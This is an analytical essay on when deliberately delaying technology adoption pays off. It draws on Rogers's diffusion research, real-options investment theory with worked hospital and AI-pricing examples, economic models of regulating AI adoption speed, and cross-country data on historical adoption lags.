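# The costs and benefits of adopting technology late on purpose

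## What deliberately late adoption means and how the claim against it can be tested

Deliberately late adoption means putting off a technology that one could already obtain and afford, in order to learn more about it or pay less for it. Examples are a hospital that lets other hospitals run a new kind of scanner for three years before buying one, and a school that keeps its textbooks while neighbouring schools try tablets. Critics usually claim that whoever waits gets left behind.

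Much of the current argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In IMD's *Companies must do more with AI, now* (2026), experts at a forum of the Swiss business school warn company leaders that they "cannot afford to wait and see". Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, argues in IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026) that falling behind may endanger countries more than the harms of AI itself. In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI a lifeline for developing economies and adds that "they must hurry". The Bank also notes, in presenting its *World Development Report 2026*, that earlier technological revolutions left much of the developing world behind.

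Talk of a race confuses adopters, who use a technology, with producers, who make or sell it. The British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026) separates the two in its motto, "Innovation creates possibility. Adoption creates prosperity." Bruno Sergi makes the same distinction in The Straits Times's *The AI race belongs to those who deploy it quickly* (2026), where he argues that deploying AI matters far more than inventing it. Yet his title still describes a race, which fits producers better. A firm that enters a market late may find that its rivals already have the customers. A hospital that buys a scanner in 2027 doesn't stop another from buying one in 2030, and the later buyer probably gets a better scanner. Evidence about producers may also apply to adopters that compete with each other, such as two factories selling the same cloth, but that needs an argument in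 each case.

A decision to wait is only one cause of late adoption. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access. Those schools are late with AI, but they didn't choose to wait. Ignorance can also delay people. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (third edition, 1983), Everett Rogers retells the story of a health worker who spent two years urging 200 families in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water. Eleven families did. One housewife who refused asked how microbes could survive in water that would drown a person, which shows a misunderstanding of microbes rather than a decision to wait for better evidence. Late adoption often has several causes at once. *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) blames the slowness of American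 companies partly on caution and partly on terrible recruitment, and only the caution is deliberate.

Rogers also gave the subject its best-known picture of how a new practice spreads through a community. The total number of adopters, plotted against time, usually forms an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, steeply once users start telling their neighbours, and slowly again when few people remain to persuade. The number of new adopters per year forms a bell curve, which Rogers divided at fixed distances from the average date of adoption, measured in standard deviations (a unit of spread). He called the first 2.5% innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards.

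This scheme sorts people only by when they adopt. The last 16% of adopters are laggards however fast a technology spreads, so being one is not evidence of loss. Rogers himself thought "laggard" was a bad name. The last people to adopt often have so little money that they can't afford to try an idea until they are nearly certain it will work.

Not everyone who adopts late is poor, though. The anthropologist Frank Cancian proposed that farmers of upper-middle standing in their village wait longer than those just below them, because they have more to lose while a new method is uncertain, and that they catch up later. These farmers would be late on purpose, since they could have adopted sooner. The evidence is suggestive at best. Cancian tested the idea on 49 datasets covering more than 6,000 farmers, and the upper-middle farmers held back in 23 of the datasets. The pattern was somewhat clearer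 in developing countries, where it appeared in 17 of 26.

### Four premises inside one claim

Someone who warns that the cautious will fall behind is asserting four things together:

1. The technology will work for this adopter.
2. The benefits lost in the meantime are large.
3. The gap will last after the late adopter joins.
4. Acting early captures the benefit.

One can check each of these separately, and a technology may pass on one count and fail on another.

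Whether a technology works depends on who uses it. Rogers describes how companies promoted infant formula to poor mothers in Latin America, Africa and Asia during the 1960s and 1970s. Formula does no harm when a family has clean water and can buy enough powder. But many of these families thinned the powder to make it last and mixed it with polluted water, and their babies got diarrhoea, which was often fatal. A mother in those conditions who kept breastfeeding protected her child.

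The benefits lost in the meantime depend on the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention, or its first use elsewhere, and its first use by a given country, firm or school. They also depend on intensity of use, meaning how widely and thoroughly people use the technology once they have it. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* finds that AI is reaching developing countries faster than earlier technologies did, but that people there use it far less intensively than people in advanced economies. By the Bank's count, low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025. These countries would seem hardly late at all if lateness were measured only by the date of first use.

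The phrase "left behind" mainly implies a lasting gap. Scurvy killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. The physician James Lind showed in 1747 that oranges and lemons cured it, but the British Navy didn't put citrus juice on its ships until 1795. Many sailors died because of the delay, but Rogers writes that the disease vanished immediately once the navy adopted citrus, so the navy got the full effect of the cure despite starting 48 years late.

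With other technologies, starting late may be a disadvantage for much longer. Some skills can be learned only by using the tool (learning by doing). Some products become more useful to each user as more people join (a network effect), so an early group can pull ahead of the rest. Justin Reich, who directs the Teaching Systems Lab at MIT, describes two possibilities for AI in schools in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026). In one, working with AI is hard to learn, so pupils should start as soon as possible. In the other, getting output from AI is easy, but judging it is hard and takes knowledge of the subject, such as plumbing or history. Pupils who began late with AI but learned their subjects well would then lose little. Reich thinks science cannot yet tell which is right.

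An early start may not capture the benefit at all. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank's report, told Fitzgerald (2026), in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*, that countries risk falling behind if they fail to build the "foundations" for using AI, by which he means power, connectivity, skills and institutions. A government could follow this advice by hurrying to build power lines and train workers while buying very little AI. A contributor to The Asset, a financial magazine, thinks the greater danger for many developing economies is adopting AI too early, and calls it "premature automation". A country that automates before it has the infrastructure, the institutions and other jobs for displaced workers may destroy work without gaining much in return. Both could be right, since a country can build the foundations quickly and still take its time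 adopting AI.

Some of the four premises can be true while others are false, so sceptics who disprove one have not disproved the rest. Even if the gap closes as soon as the late adopter takes up the technology, the adopter has still gone without its benefits in the meantime, as did the sailors who died of scurvy between 1747 and 1795.

### When the technology arrives by itself

The definition of deliberate lateness assumes that the adopter controls the date, but organisations often do not. Reich and the journalist Jesse Dukes explain why in Kappan, a magazine for educators. Schools adopt most of their technology, such as interactive whiteboards, through some kind of process. At best, a committee compares products, a few classrooms run a pilot, the district buys, and teachers get training. What Reich calls an arrival technology skips this process and enters the school with its users. Pupils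 brought in pocket calculators, mobile phones and Wikipedia this way, and ChatGPT after November 2022.

Reich and Dukes interviewed 35 American teachers during the first full school year after ChatGPT's release. One, in Oregon, returned from a two-year break to find that all her pupils had switched to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. She eventually worked out that Bing gave them free access to GPT-4, a model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Nobody had warned her, and she had no training or policy. Teachers also bring in AI tools on their own, and software companies add AI features to products that schools chose years earlier. Phones and laptops spread slowly enough for schools to write rules as they arrived, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 60 days, which made writing rules harder.

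According to the World Bank, more than half a billion people had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, but even in advanced economies only about 8% of firms had adopted AI intentionally. Presumably many of those people used it at work, for firms that had not officially adopted it.

A school or firm in this position can still take its time over purchases, training and changes to the curriculum, but it has to deal with the tool now, and delay there has its own drawbacks. The Byram Hills school district, north of New York City, was still comparing AI platforms designed for schools, with filters and privacy protection, when five of its students said at a staff event that they would use ChatGPT instead whenever they could.

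Even so, Reich and Dukes reject the idea that schools must keep a technology because it has arrived. Some schools that once allowed phones now lock them in pouches. For a tool of this kind, the closest option to adopting late on purpose is probably to restrict it at first and loosen the rules as evidence comes in.

### What has to be weighed

A late adopter forgoes the technology's benefits while it waits and may still trail earlier adopters after it joins. In return, it can get a lower price and a better product, and avoid failures and harms. Deliberately late adoption is worthwhile when these gains exceed the losses.

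Avoiding failures matters most when the spending is a sunk cost, which the buyer cannot recover if the decision turns out wrong. Avoiding harms matters most when the damage appears only after many people have used the technology for some time, as with infant formula. Several of these gains depend on the option value of waiting, which is the gain from being able to decide after more is known. This value exists only if somebody else adopts first or researchers run tests. Rogers likened each new adoption to a learning trial for the whole community, and there are no such trials if everybody waits.

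The costs and benefits of adopting late are hard to weigh because they consist largely of gains missed and losses avoided. When a patient dies for lack of a drug that regulators have not yet approved, records seldom attribute the death to the delay. Schools do not keep accounts of the useless equipment they decided not to buy. The costs and benefits also come in different units, and no exchange rate between lives, test scores and money will satisfy everyone.

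### How historical cases mislead

Judging an adopter's choice requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if it had chosen otherwise. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so writers compare early adopters with late ones and draw conclusions from the difference.

Many of these lessons suffer from survivor bias, the error of judging a strategy only by those who came through it. Research on the spread of innovations began with farm improvements such as hybrid corn, which was profitable for every Iowa farmer in a 1943 study. For them, adopting early simply meant earning more sooner. If farmers had tried the seed and dropped it, there would have been no S-curve to study. Looking back on some 3,000 publications, Rogers complained that "we know too much about innovation successes, and not enough about innovation failures". Market pioneers, the first firms to enter a market,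 also look more successful than they were because later surveys leave out those that failed early.

Hindsight biases the choice of cases. The Navy's 48-year delay over citrus is an argument for adopting quickly only to someone who already knows which scurvy remedy worked. At the time, several remedies had supporters, and Captain Cook's reports from the Pacific did not support citrus. Lind's experiment compared oranges and lemons with seawater, vinegar, cider, nutmeg and an acid called elixir of vitriol. A navy eager to adopt every promising cure might well have issued vinegar first. This hardly excuses the delay, because Lind's citrus patients recovered within days and other naval doctors could have repeated the trial.

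Sceptics also choose their examples with hindsight. MIT News' *On technology in schools, think evolution, not revolution* quotes Thomas Edison, who was promoting motion pictures in 1913 when he declared that "Books will soon be obsolete in the public schools". A collection of such failed predictions would always make waiting look wise.

The effects of poverty are easily mistaken for the effects of adopting late. In a study of Colombian villages by Rogers and a colleague, the first farmers to take up new methods averaged 30 trips a year to a city, and the last averaged 0.3. In Brazil, early adopters had much larger farms than late ones. If early adopters later earned more, their land and connections may explain the difference as well as their timing does. The World Bank's remark about earlier technological revolutions is weak evidence against waiting for the same reason. Many of the countries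 never had the option of adopting sooner, so their history doesn't show what a government would lose by choosing to wait.

Counting forced delay as deliberate can also make late adoption look better than it is. Reich and Dukes write that when interactive whiteboards came into fashion, affluent schools spent enormous amounts of money and time on them that could have gone to helping children, while schools that could not afford the boards avoided the waste. Those schools benefited from being late, but they were late because of tight budgets, which would have delayed them just as long with a technology that worked.

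## When waiting pays: uncertainty, falling prices and learning from others

The schools that could not afford interactive whiteboards avoided a mistake by luck. A buyer who has the money needs a reason to wait, and economists have spent four decades working out how much waiting is worth. Their answers depend on how much money a bad purchase would waste, how much the buyer would learn in a year, how fast the price is falling, and what the technology would have earned in the meantime.

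### A purchase worked through

Suppose a hospital is considering a new kind of scanner that costs $100,000 and has no resale value, so the purchase is a sunk cost. The scanner brings benefits worth $15,000 in its first year. By the end of that year, studies from other hospitals will show whether the scanner works well. Its remaining years of use will then be worth either $180,000 or $40,000, with equal chances. The hospital discounts the future at 10% a year, so $110,000 next year is worth the same to it as $100,000 today.

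If the hospital buys now, it spends 100, gains 15 in the first year and owns something that will be worth 110 on average a year from now, or 100 in today's money. Its net gain is 15, so under the usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs, it should buy.

If the hospital waits, it loses the 15. But a year later it buys only if the scanner is good, paying 100 for something worth 180. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 80 / 1.1 = 36.4, more than twice the gain from buying now, even though the scanner is a good purchase on average. The hospital gains by waiting because it avoids spending 100 on a machine worth 40.

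Small changes to the example can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Value of buying now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 36.4 |
| The scanner will certainly be worth 110 | 15 | 9.1 |
| The scanner will be worth either 210 or 10 | 15 | 50 |
| The first-year benefits are 40 | 40 | 36.4 |
| The seller will refund the full 100 after a year | 42.3 | 36.4 |
| Nobody learns anything during the year | 15 | 9.1 |

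Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if the buyer will learn more in the meantime. If a hospital would learn nothing new about a scanner by waiting a year, it would face the same uncertainty then and would have gone without the scanner, so it should buy now. If it would learn how good the scanner is during that year, greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, because the hospital can refuse a bad scanner, however bad it is, and gains more from a very good one.

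A full refund removes the case for waiting because the hospital can then try the scanner at little risk. Even a refund of 87 of the 100 would make buying now as good as waiting. Rentals, trial periods and cancellable subscriptions therefore offer much of the protection of waiting, and the customer also gets the first year's benefits.

The hospital in this example can act only now or in a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved the harder problem of an investor who can act at any time while the value of the project keeps changing. They begin with a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, but the government can reverse a decision to postpone at any time. They argue that the government should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

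To find the margin, they let the project's value, V, move at random. Its growth rate has a constant average, α, and a constant variance, σ², which measures how widely it swings. The investor pays a fixed cost, F, to obtain V. The best plan is to wait until V reaches F × ε/(ε − 1), where r is the interest rate and ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r. If α is zero and σ² equals r, then ε is 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

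An interest rate of 2% and a variance of 0.02 are enough to produce a threshold of twice the cost, and McDonald and Siegel put the variance of the stock market at about 0.04. At that variance and the same interest rate, their formula gives a threshold of 2.6 times the cost. The journal version of their paper (1986) reaches the same rule of thumb, twice the cost, for risk-averse investors with diversified portfolios. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later built a textbook on this reasoning, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

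People who urge speed often reply that the opportunity will soon be gone. McDonald and Siegel consider a version of the problem in which the opportunity may become worthless, for instance because somebody else launches a better product. This risk makes the investor less patient, exactly as a higher interest rate would. With the 2% interest rate and the variance of 0.02, a 10% chance each year that the opportunity vanishes lowers the threshold for investing from 2 times the cost to 1.33 times. The risk is a good argument against waiting only for those whose opportunity really can vanish, such as an inventor with an unprotected product. A hospital that wants a scanner usually isn't in that position, since manufacturers will still sell scanners next year.

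There is some evidence that businesses behave as the theory predicts. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with decisions by Canadian copper mines to expand their capacity. The theory explains both the size and the timing of the expansions well, and the data reject the simpler rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs. The study doesn't show that the owners who waited longer ended up richer. Copper is also an unusually favourable case for waiting, because its price is public and a mine owner can follow the market without mining. Information about a new technology is often harder to get.

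### What falling prices add

A falling price is a reason to wait even when the buyer knows what the technology is worth. If the scanner's price drops from 100 to 70 within the year, waiting is worth 50 to the uncertain hospital, because it gains 110 instead of 80 if the scanner is good. A hospital that was certain the scanner would be worth 110 would gain 36.4 by waiting and 15 by buying now. For that hospital, a price drop of more than 6.5% would justify a year's delay.

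AI prices are falling much faster than that. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases the estimate on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

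A museum that wants AI to transcribe its archive might face a price of 1,000 today and value having the transcripts at 100 a year. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the job will cost 77 next year and 6 the year after. By waiting one year, the museum saves 923 and loses 100 worth of use, so it should wait. Waiting a second year would save only another 71, so it should buy after the first. Even a very fast price decline therefore justifies only a short delay, because the remaining savings soon fall below the value of a year's use. A slower decline can justify a longer delay. If the price fell 5-fold a year, the job would cost 200 after one year and 40 after two, and the museum should wait both years.

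Roodman and Bye also find that the price falls fastest just after AI first reaches a given level of performance, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is down to 4.7-fold a year. One explanation they offer is that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. Buyers who wait a few months avoid most of this premium.

However, most organisations don't buy AI the way the hospital buys a scanner. They pay as they use it, so they get next year's lower price whether or not they start this year. An office that begins now with a task worth more than today's price loses nothing when the price falls. Falling prices give an organisation a reason to wait only if it must spend money upfront that it cannot recover. Much of that spending goes on things like training staff and tidying up data, which Epoch's figures do not cover. Suppose that, in the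 original example, the AI accounts for 10 of the initial outlay of 100. A 13-fold price drop then raises the value of waiting only from 36.4 to 40.6. If the AI accounted for the entire 100, waiting would be worth 93.

Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. One reader commented under their article that finished work also requires retries and a person to check the result before anyone relies on it, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. This seems right for a hospital or a law firm.

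### Deploying, piloting or waiting

A firm considering AI can often try it on a small scale instead of buying it or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares these three choices. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI and business software, and discloses that the subject could affect the value of investments held. The paper uses theory and made-up numbers, with no data from real firms.

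At the first of two dates, the firm deploys AI fully, runs a pilot or waits. At the second, it sees how much AI has improved and, if it has not yet deployed, decides whether to do so.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m₀ and M | How capable AI is at the first date, and at the second |
| E[M] | The average value that the firm expects for M |
| k₀ | The firm's skill at using AI to begin with, including its data and its staff |
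| A | How much is at stake in the work; each period's surplus is A × skill × capability |
| I | The sunk cost of deploying fully |
| p | The cost of a pilot |
| d and ℓ | The skill gained by deploying fully, and by running a pilot |
| ρ | The share of later AI progress that an installed system can make use of, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | How much weight the firm gives to money at the second date |

The value of each choice is then:

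- Deploy: A·k₀·m₀ − I + δ·A·(k₀ + d)·[m₀ + ρ(E[M] − m₀)]
- Wait: δ·E[the larger of A·k₀·M − I and 0]
- Pilot: −p + δ·E[the larger of A·(k₀ + ℓ)·M − I and 0]

A firm that deploys earns a surplus at once, but its system benefits from only part of the later progress. If ρ is 0.2, it misses four fifths of the improvement, perhaps because the firm built everything around one supplier's model. A firm that waits or runs a pilot can use the best AI available at the second date. It can also decline to deploy, which is why the formulas for both options contain "the larger of" a profit and zero. The pilot costs something but gives the firm more skill when it makes the second decision.

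Tewari's main finding is that faster AI progress can weaken the case for deploying today. In one illustration, AI's capability is 1 now and the firm expects it to reach 1.8. If the installed system can use 20% of that future progress, deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117, so a pilot is the best choice. If it can use 80%, deploying is worth 0.358 and is clearly the best choice. Deploying becomes the best choice once the system can use about 48%. If the firm instead expects capability to reach 2.4, the pilot's value rises to 0.726, and that threshold rises to 73%.

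This result depends on ρ, so a buyer needs to know how easily it could later replace the AI model inside a system. The advice to run a pilot depends instead on how much a pilot teaches. Tewari assumes that a pilot teaches twice as much as full deployment (0.4 against 0.2) for 6% of the cost. If it taught only as much as full deployment, its value in the first illustration would fall to −0.045 and the firm should wait. Tewari concedes that a pilot is worth little if it produces a polished demonstration but no lasting skill, and recommends that firms decide in advance which results would lead them to deploy and which to stop. But many people think firms learn mainly from real use, and if they are right, Tewari's numbers overstate how much a pilot teaches.

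The main model also leaves out competition, which Tewari adds afterwards as a fixed penalty for delay. If the firm expects a capability of 2.4 and has a ρ of 0.2, the penalty must exceed 0.71, nearly the whole value of the pilot, before deploying now becomes the better choice. But a fixed penalty cannot represent competition in which each firm's best move depends on what its rivals do. The model therefore suits a hospital or a tax office better than a retailer whose competitors already use AI to set prices.

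Some firms seem to hold back as these models predict. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, which found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the value of waiting.

### If everyone waits

The hospital in the original example could benefit from waiting because other hospitals were buying the scanner and reporting their results. Learning by waiting means gaining knowledge as time passes, including by watching other users, so it often depends on someone else adopting earlier.

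Suppose there are only two hospitals, and they find out how good the scanner is only if at least one buys it. A hospital that buys now gains 15, whatever the other does. A hospital that waits gains 36.4 if the other buys, but only 9.1 if neither does, because it has learnt nothing. Each would like the other to buy first. Together they gain 51.4 if one buys and the other waits, but only 18.2 if both wait.

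Each hospital is free-riding, hoping to benefit from something the other pays for. If neither knows what the other will do, they may well both wait. In equilibrium, where neither hospital could do better by changing its odds of buying, each buys with a probability of 22%, so there is a 61% chance that nobody buys. If the first-year benefit were 5 instead of 15, neither hospital would ever go first, even though together they would gain 41.4 if one did.

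Competing firms have an additional reason to hold back, because they can learn from each other's launches. Jensen's *Innovative leadership* studies firms deciding whether to launch a new product, such as a breakfast menu at a fast-food chain. Launching requires a one-off payment, and nobody knows beforehand whether demand will be high. If success is very likely, all the firms launch immediately, and if it's very unlikely, none ever does. In between, some firms wait to see how the first launches go.

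Jensen shows that better prospects can produce fewer pioneers. When firms are more optimistic to begin with, good news from the first launch may be enough to bring in another competitor, who takes part of the pioneer's profit. A firm that foresees this may decide not to launch first. In one of Jensen's examples, one firm goes first when the firms put the chance of high demand at 29.8%, but none does at 30%.

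Jensen also finds that the strongest firm may choose to be late. In Jensen's example, three firms face a market that will have room for two if the product succeeds. The leading firm can be confident of getting a place later, so it can let another firm test the market. Waiting is worth 0.262 to the leader, and launching first is worth 0.041. A weaker firm gains nothing by waiting, because the leader would take the remaining place, so it launches first. Observers could therefore mistake the leader's delay for a sign of weakness.

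All these results assume that adopters' experience is public. Jensen admits this is a simplification, but points out that anyone can count the customers in a restaurant. Similarly, every hospital can read the published trials of a scanner. But a competitor can't easily observe how a particular firm fits AI into its procedures, and might not be able to use that knowledge anyway. Firms that wait learn less in such cases, so they have less reason to wait.

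Free-riding does not usually stop a technology from spreading, because adopters differ. A hospital that would gain more than 36.4 from the scanner in its first year should buy it whatever the others do, and the rest can learn from its experience. If there is no such hospital, the others can pay one to go first. In the two-hospital example, the one that waits could give the pioneer 10.7, leaving each with 25.7. Governments can do the same on a larger scale by paying for trials and publishing the results.

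### Delay chosen for a whole society

A hospital that waits to buy a technology can learn from other hospitals that buy it, but a government that delays the technology for everybody also prevents the use that might have shown whether the delay was necessary. Drug regulators deal with this by requiring companies to test a drug on volunteers before selling it. For other technologies, economists disagree about how much society can learn before people use them widely, so they give opposite advice.

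Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for slow adoption. They imagine an economy with many sectors, all of which use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date. The disaster would harm every sector using the technology, and the harm would be greater the more capable the technology had become. Some sectors would then be unable to switch back. They suggest ChatGPT in secondary schools as a possible example, since it may be impossible to remove even if it turns out to harm learning.

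In the model, society learns by letting time pass, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. If society initially sees a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would take ten years on average to cause a disaster, then after ten years without one the estimate falls to about 8%. A sector should switch once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster in the near future, times the chance that the sector gets stuck with the technology, times the damage if it does. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore switch first. The more dangerous ones should follow as the evidence improves, so adoption is slow at first and speeds up later.

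They also conclude, much as Tewari does, that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. A technology that improves quickly would do more damage in a disaster. And if its benefits will be enormous later, a short delay at the start makes little difference to the total. The argument depends on their assumption that harm grows in proportion to capability and outweighs the benefits if a disaster happens. It would fail if more capable AI were also safer.

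In this model, unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for social media companies. Taxes set separately for each sector would solve the problem. If the government can't set them, it can still improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

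The case for delay depends mainly on the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, and that more use makes discovery more likely.

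A numerical version shows how much this matters. Take a technology that brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each period. Society gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. If nobody could learn anything, using the technology would lose 0.4 per period on average, and society should leave it alone. With learning, there are three possibilities:

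- **Only use reveals the harm, and society can withdraw the technology.** Society should adopt it everywhere at once. It expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but it then knows the truth, and the 65% chance of a harmless technology is worth 0.585 in the second period. The overall gain is 0.185.
- **Only use reveals the harm, and society cannot withdraw the technology.** Society should not adopt it at all. If the chance of harm were 25% instead of 35%, it should adopt at half scale in the first period, as a compromise between learning more and getting stuck with less.
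- **Laboratory tests reveal the harm in the first period.** Society should wait for the results. It avoids the loss of 0.4 and gains the full 0.585.

In the published version of the paper, Gans (2025) concludes that the case for delaying AI depends heavily on how regulators learn about harms. That seems correct, and the same is true of his own argument for speed, because he assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period. Some harms take much longer to appear, so wide adoption would expose everyone to them before anyone learned of them.

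He also assumes that the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to the share of society using the technology. This underestimates how well small trials detect common harms. If a harm affects one user in 100, a trial with 300 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, the trial would need about 30,000 people for the same chance. Some harms may appear only with mass use, such as the effect on elections when everyone has access to a tool for producing disinformation, and these may also be the hardest to undo.

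Gans's practical advice is more moderate than full adoption. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called on laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans argues that society should instead run more small-scale experiments, to find harms while it can still limit the damage. This advice fits technologies that are hard to withdraw, for which partial adoption can be best. In his model of a technology that society can withdraw freely, the best choice is always full adoption or none.

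Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning, with society learning some things by scaling a technology up and others by letting time pass. They also include a problem that regulators face in practice, which is that an AI company decides how fast to go, knows at least as much as the regulator, and cares less than the rest of society about what happens if things go wrong.

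Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator sets a ceiling on how far the company may scale up the technology, and the company is free to choose any level below it. The regulator sets the ceiling at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and can raise it as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of taxes or caps gives society a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

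The proof relies on the company being more willing to take risks than society is. If the company still goes slower than the speed limit because it has found a problem that the regulator doesn't know about, society would have wanted it to slow down too. So the regulator can leave that decision to the company and only has to stop it from going too fast. The paper also shows that the speed limit is the only such policy that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. This matters because companies might otherwise speed up or hold back just to influence the next set of rules.

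The result depends on the assumptions that society cannot reverse the scaling up and that the company is more willing to gamble than society. A speed limit would not make overly cautious users adopt faster. For example, a hospital might reject a good diagnostic tool because it fears lawsuits over the tool's mistakes and gets no credit for the patients the tool helps. To get such a hospital to move faster, a government would need to offer subsidies or legal protection.

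Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide where the ceiling for AI should be and who would enforce it. They support caution in principle, but in hindsight they think the 2023 letter calling for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm since then and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. If they are right, a pause would have delayed some of the evidence that was supposed to justify ending it.

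## What delay cost where the technology worked

Waiting does the most harm when the technology works, because each year of delay is a year without it. That is why people who warn about being left behind often cite steam power, electricity, better seed and life-saving drugs. Late adopters lost out in many of these cases, but most had not chosen to wait, and many caught up later.

### Countries that were decades late

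*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) traces the spread of 25 technologies through 139 countries. The oldest is a yarn-spinning machine from 1779, and the newest is the internet, which the paper dates to 1983. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. The average lag was 130 years for spinning machines, 49 for telephones, 36 for cars and 6 for the internet.

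The economic historian Angus Maddison classed 17 countries as Western. In 1820 their average income was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times.

Over the same period, new technologies began reaching non-Western countries much sooner. The trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one, while a technology invented in 1983 took about 11 and 14 years. But the gap in intensity of use grew. After allowing for differences in income, non-Western countries used the technologies of 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and the technologies of 1983 about 24% as intensively.

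For many countries nobody recorded when the first telephone or tractor arrived, so Comin and Mestieri work out the date from the shape of the diffusion curve, which plots a country's use of a technology, relative to its income, against time. On a logarithmic scale the curve climbs steeply at first and then bends towards a gentler straight line. They assume that a technology's curve has the same shape in every country but may sit further to the right or lower down. A country that adopts 20 years later has a curve 20 years further to the right, and this shift is its adoption lag. A country that ends up with half as many telephones for its income has a lower curve, and this drop measures its intensity of use.

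The bend in the curve shows when a country started using the technology. It comes from the term ln(t − τ − D), where t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the country started. Going from 5 years of use to 6 raises this term by 0.18, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by only 0.02. A country whose use is still climbing steeply must therefore have started recently, even if the records of its first years are missing. The method fails if the records cover only the straight part of the curve. Comin and Mestieri obtained plausible and precise estimates of the lag for 1,189 of their 1,841 pairs of country and technology. When they let the shape of the curve vary between countries, the data were consistent with a common shape in 94% of cases.

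To estimate how these differences affect income, the paper puts the trends into a model of economic growth. In the model, the best available technology improves slowly until 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine, and then fast enough to raise incomes by 2% a year. Countries differ only in how late they adopt technologies and how intensively they use them. The simulated income gap between Western and other countries widens 2.95-fold from 1820 to 2000. The actual gap widened 3.9-fold, so the spread of technology accounts for about 75% of it. An earlier version of the paper put the share at 80%.

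Late arrival explains about half of the widening of the income gap during the nineteenth century. In the simulation, the gap grows by 32% by 1900, but by only 16% if intensity of use stays at its early level. In the twentieth century, the lags shrank fastest in the countries that had been latest, which helped them catch up. If their intensity of use had not fallen further behind the West's, the income gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. Late arrival alone would thus have been a temporary handicap, but it would have lasted most of two centuries, and the people who lived through it never got the lost income back.

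This is the best evidence that lateness is expensive, but it has weaknesses. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain the lags, so a common cause such as bad government may have made countries both late and poor. They also assume that a country starting 20 years late will always use 20-year-old versions. With their assumed improvement of 0.7% a year, its technology is permanently about 13% less productive. Real latecomers can often do better. For example, a country that built its telephone network in the 1990s could install digital exchanges straight away.

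Most of this lateness can't have been deliberate. Waiting to learn more or pay less might justify a delay of a few years, but spinning machines were already known to work by 1850. Comin and Mestieri mention other obstacles, such as a lack of credit, a lack of roads for cars, and interest groups that use politics to restrict a technology. Those groups do delay adoption on purpose, but to protect their own incomes. Many of the countries were also colonies for much of the period. The 75% is a poor guide for a government that could adopt now but prefers to wait three years, because it wouldn't face the obstacles that kept intensity of use low after adoption.

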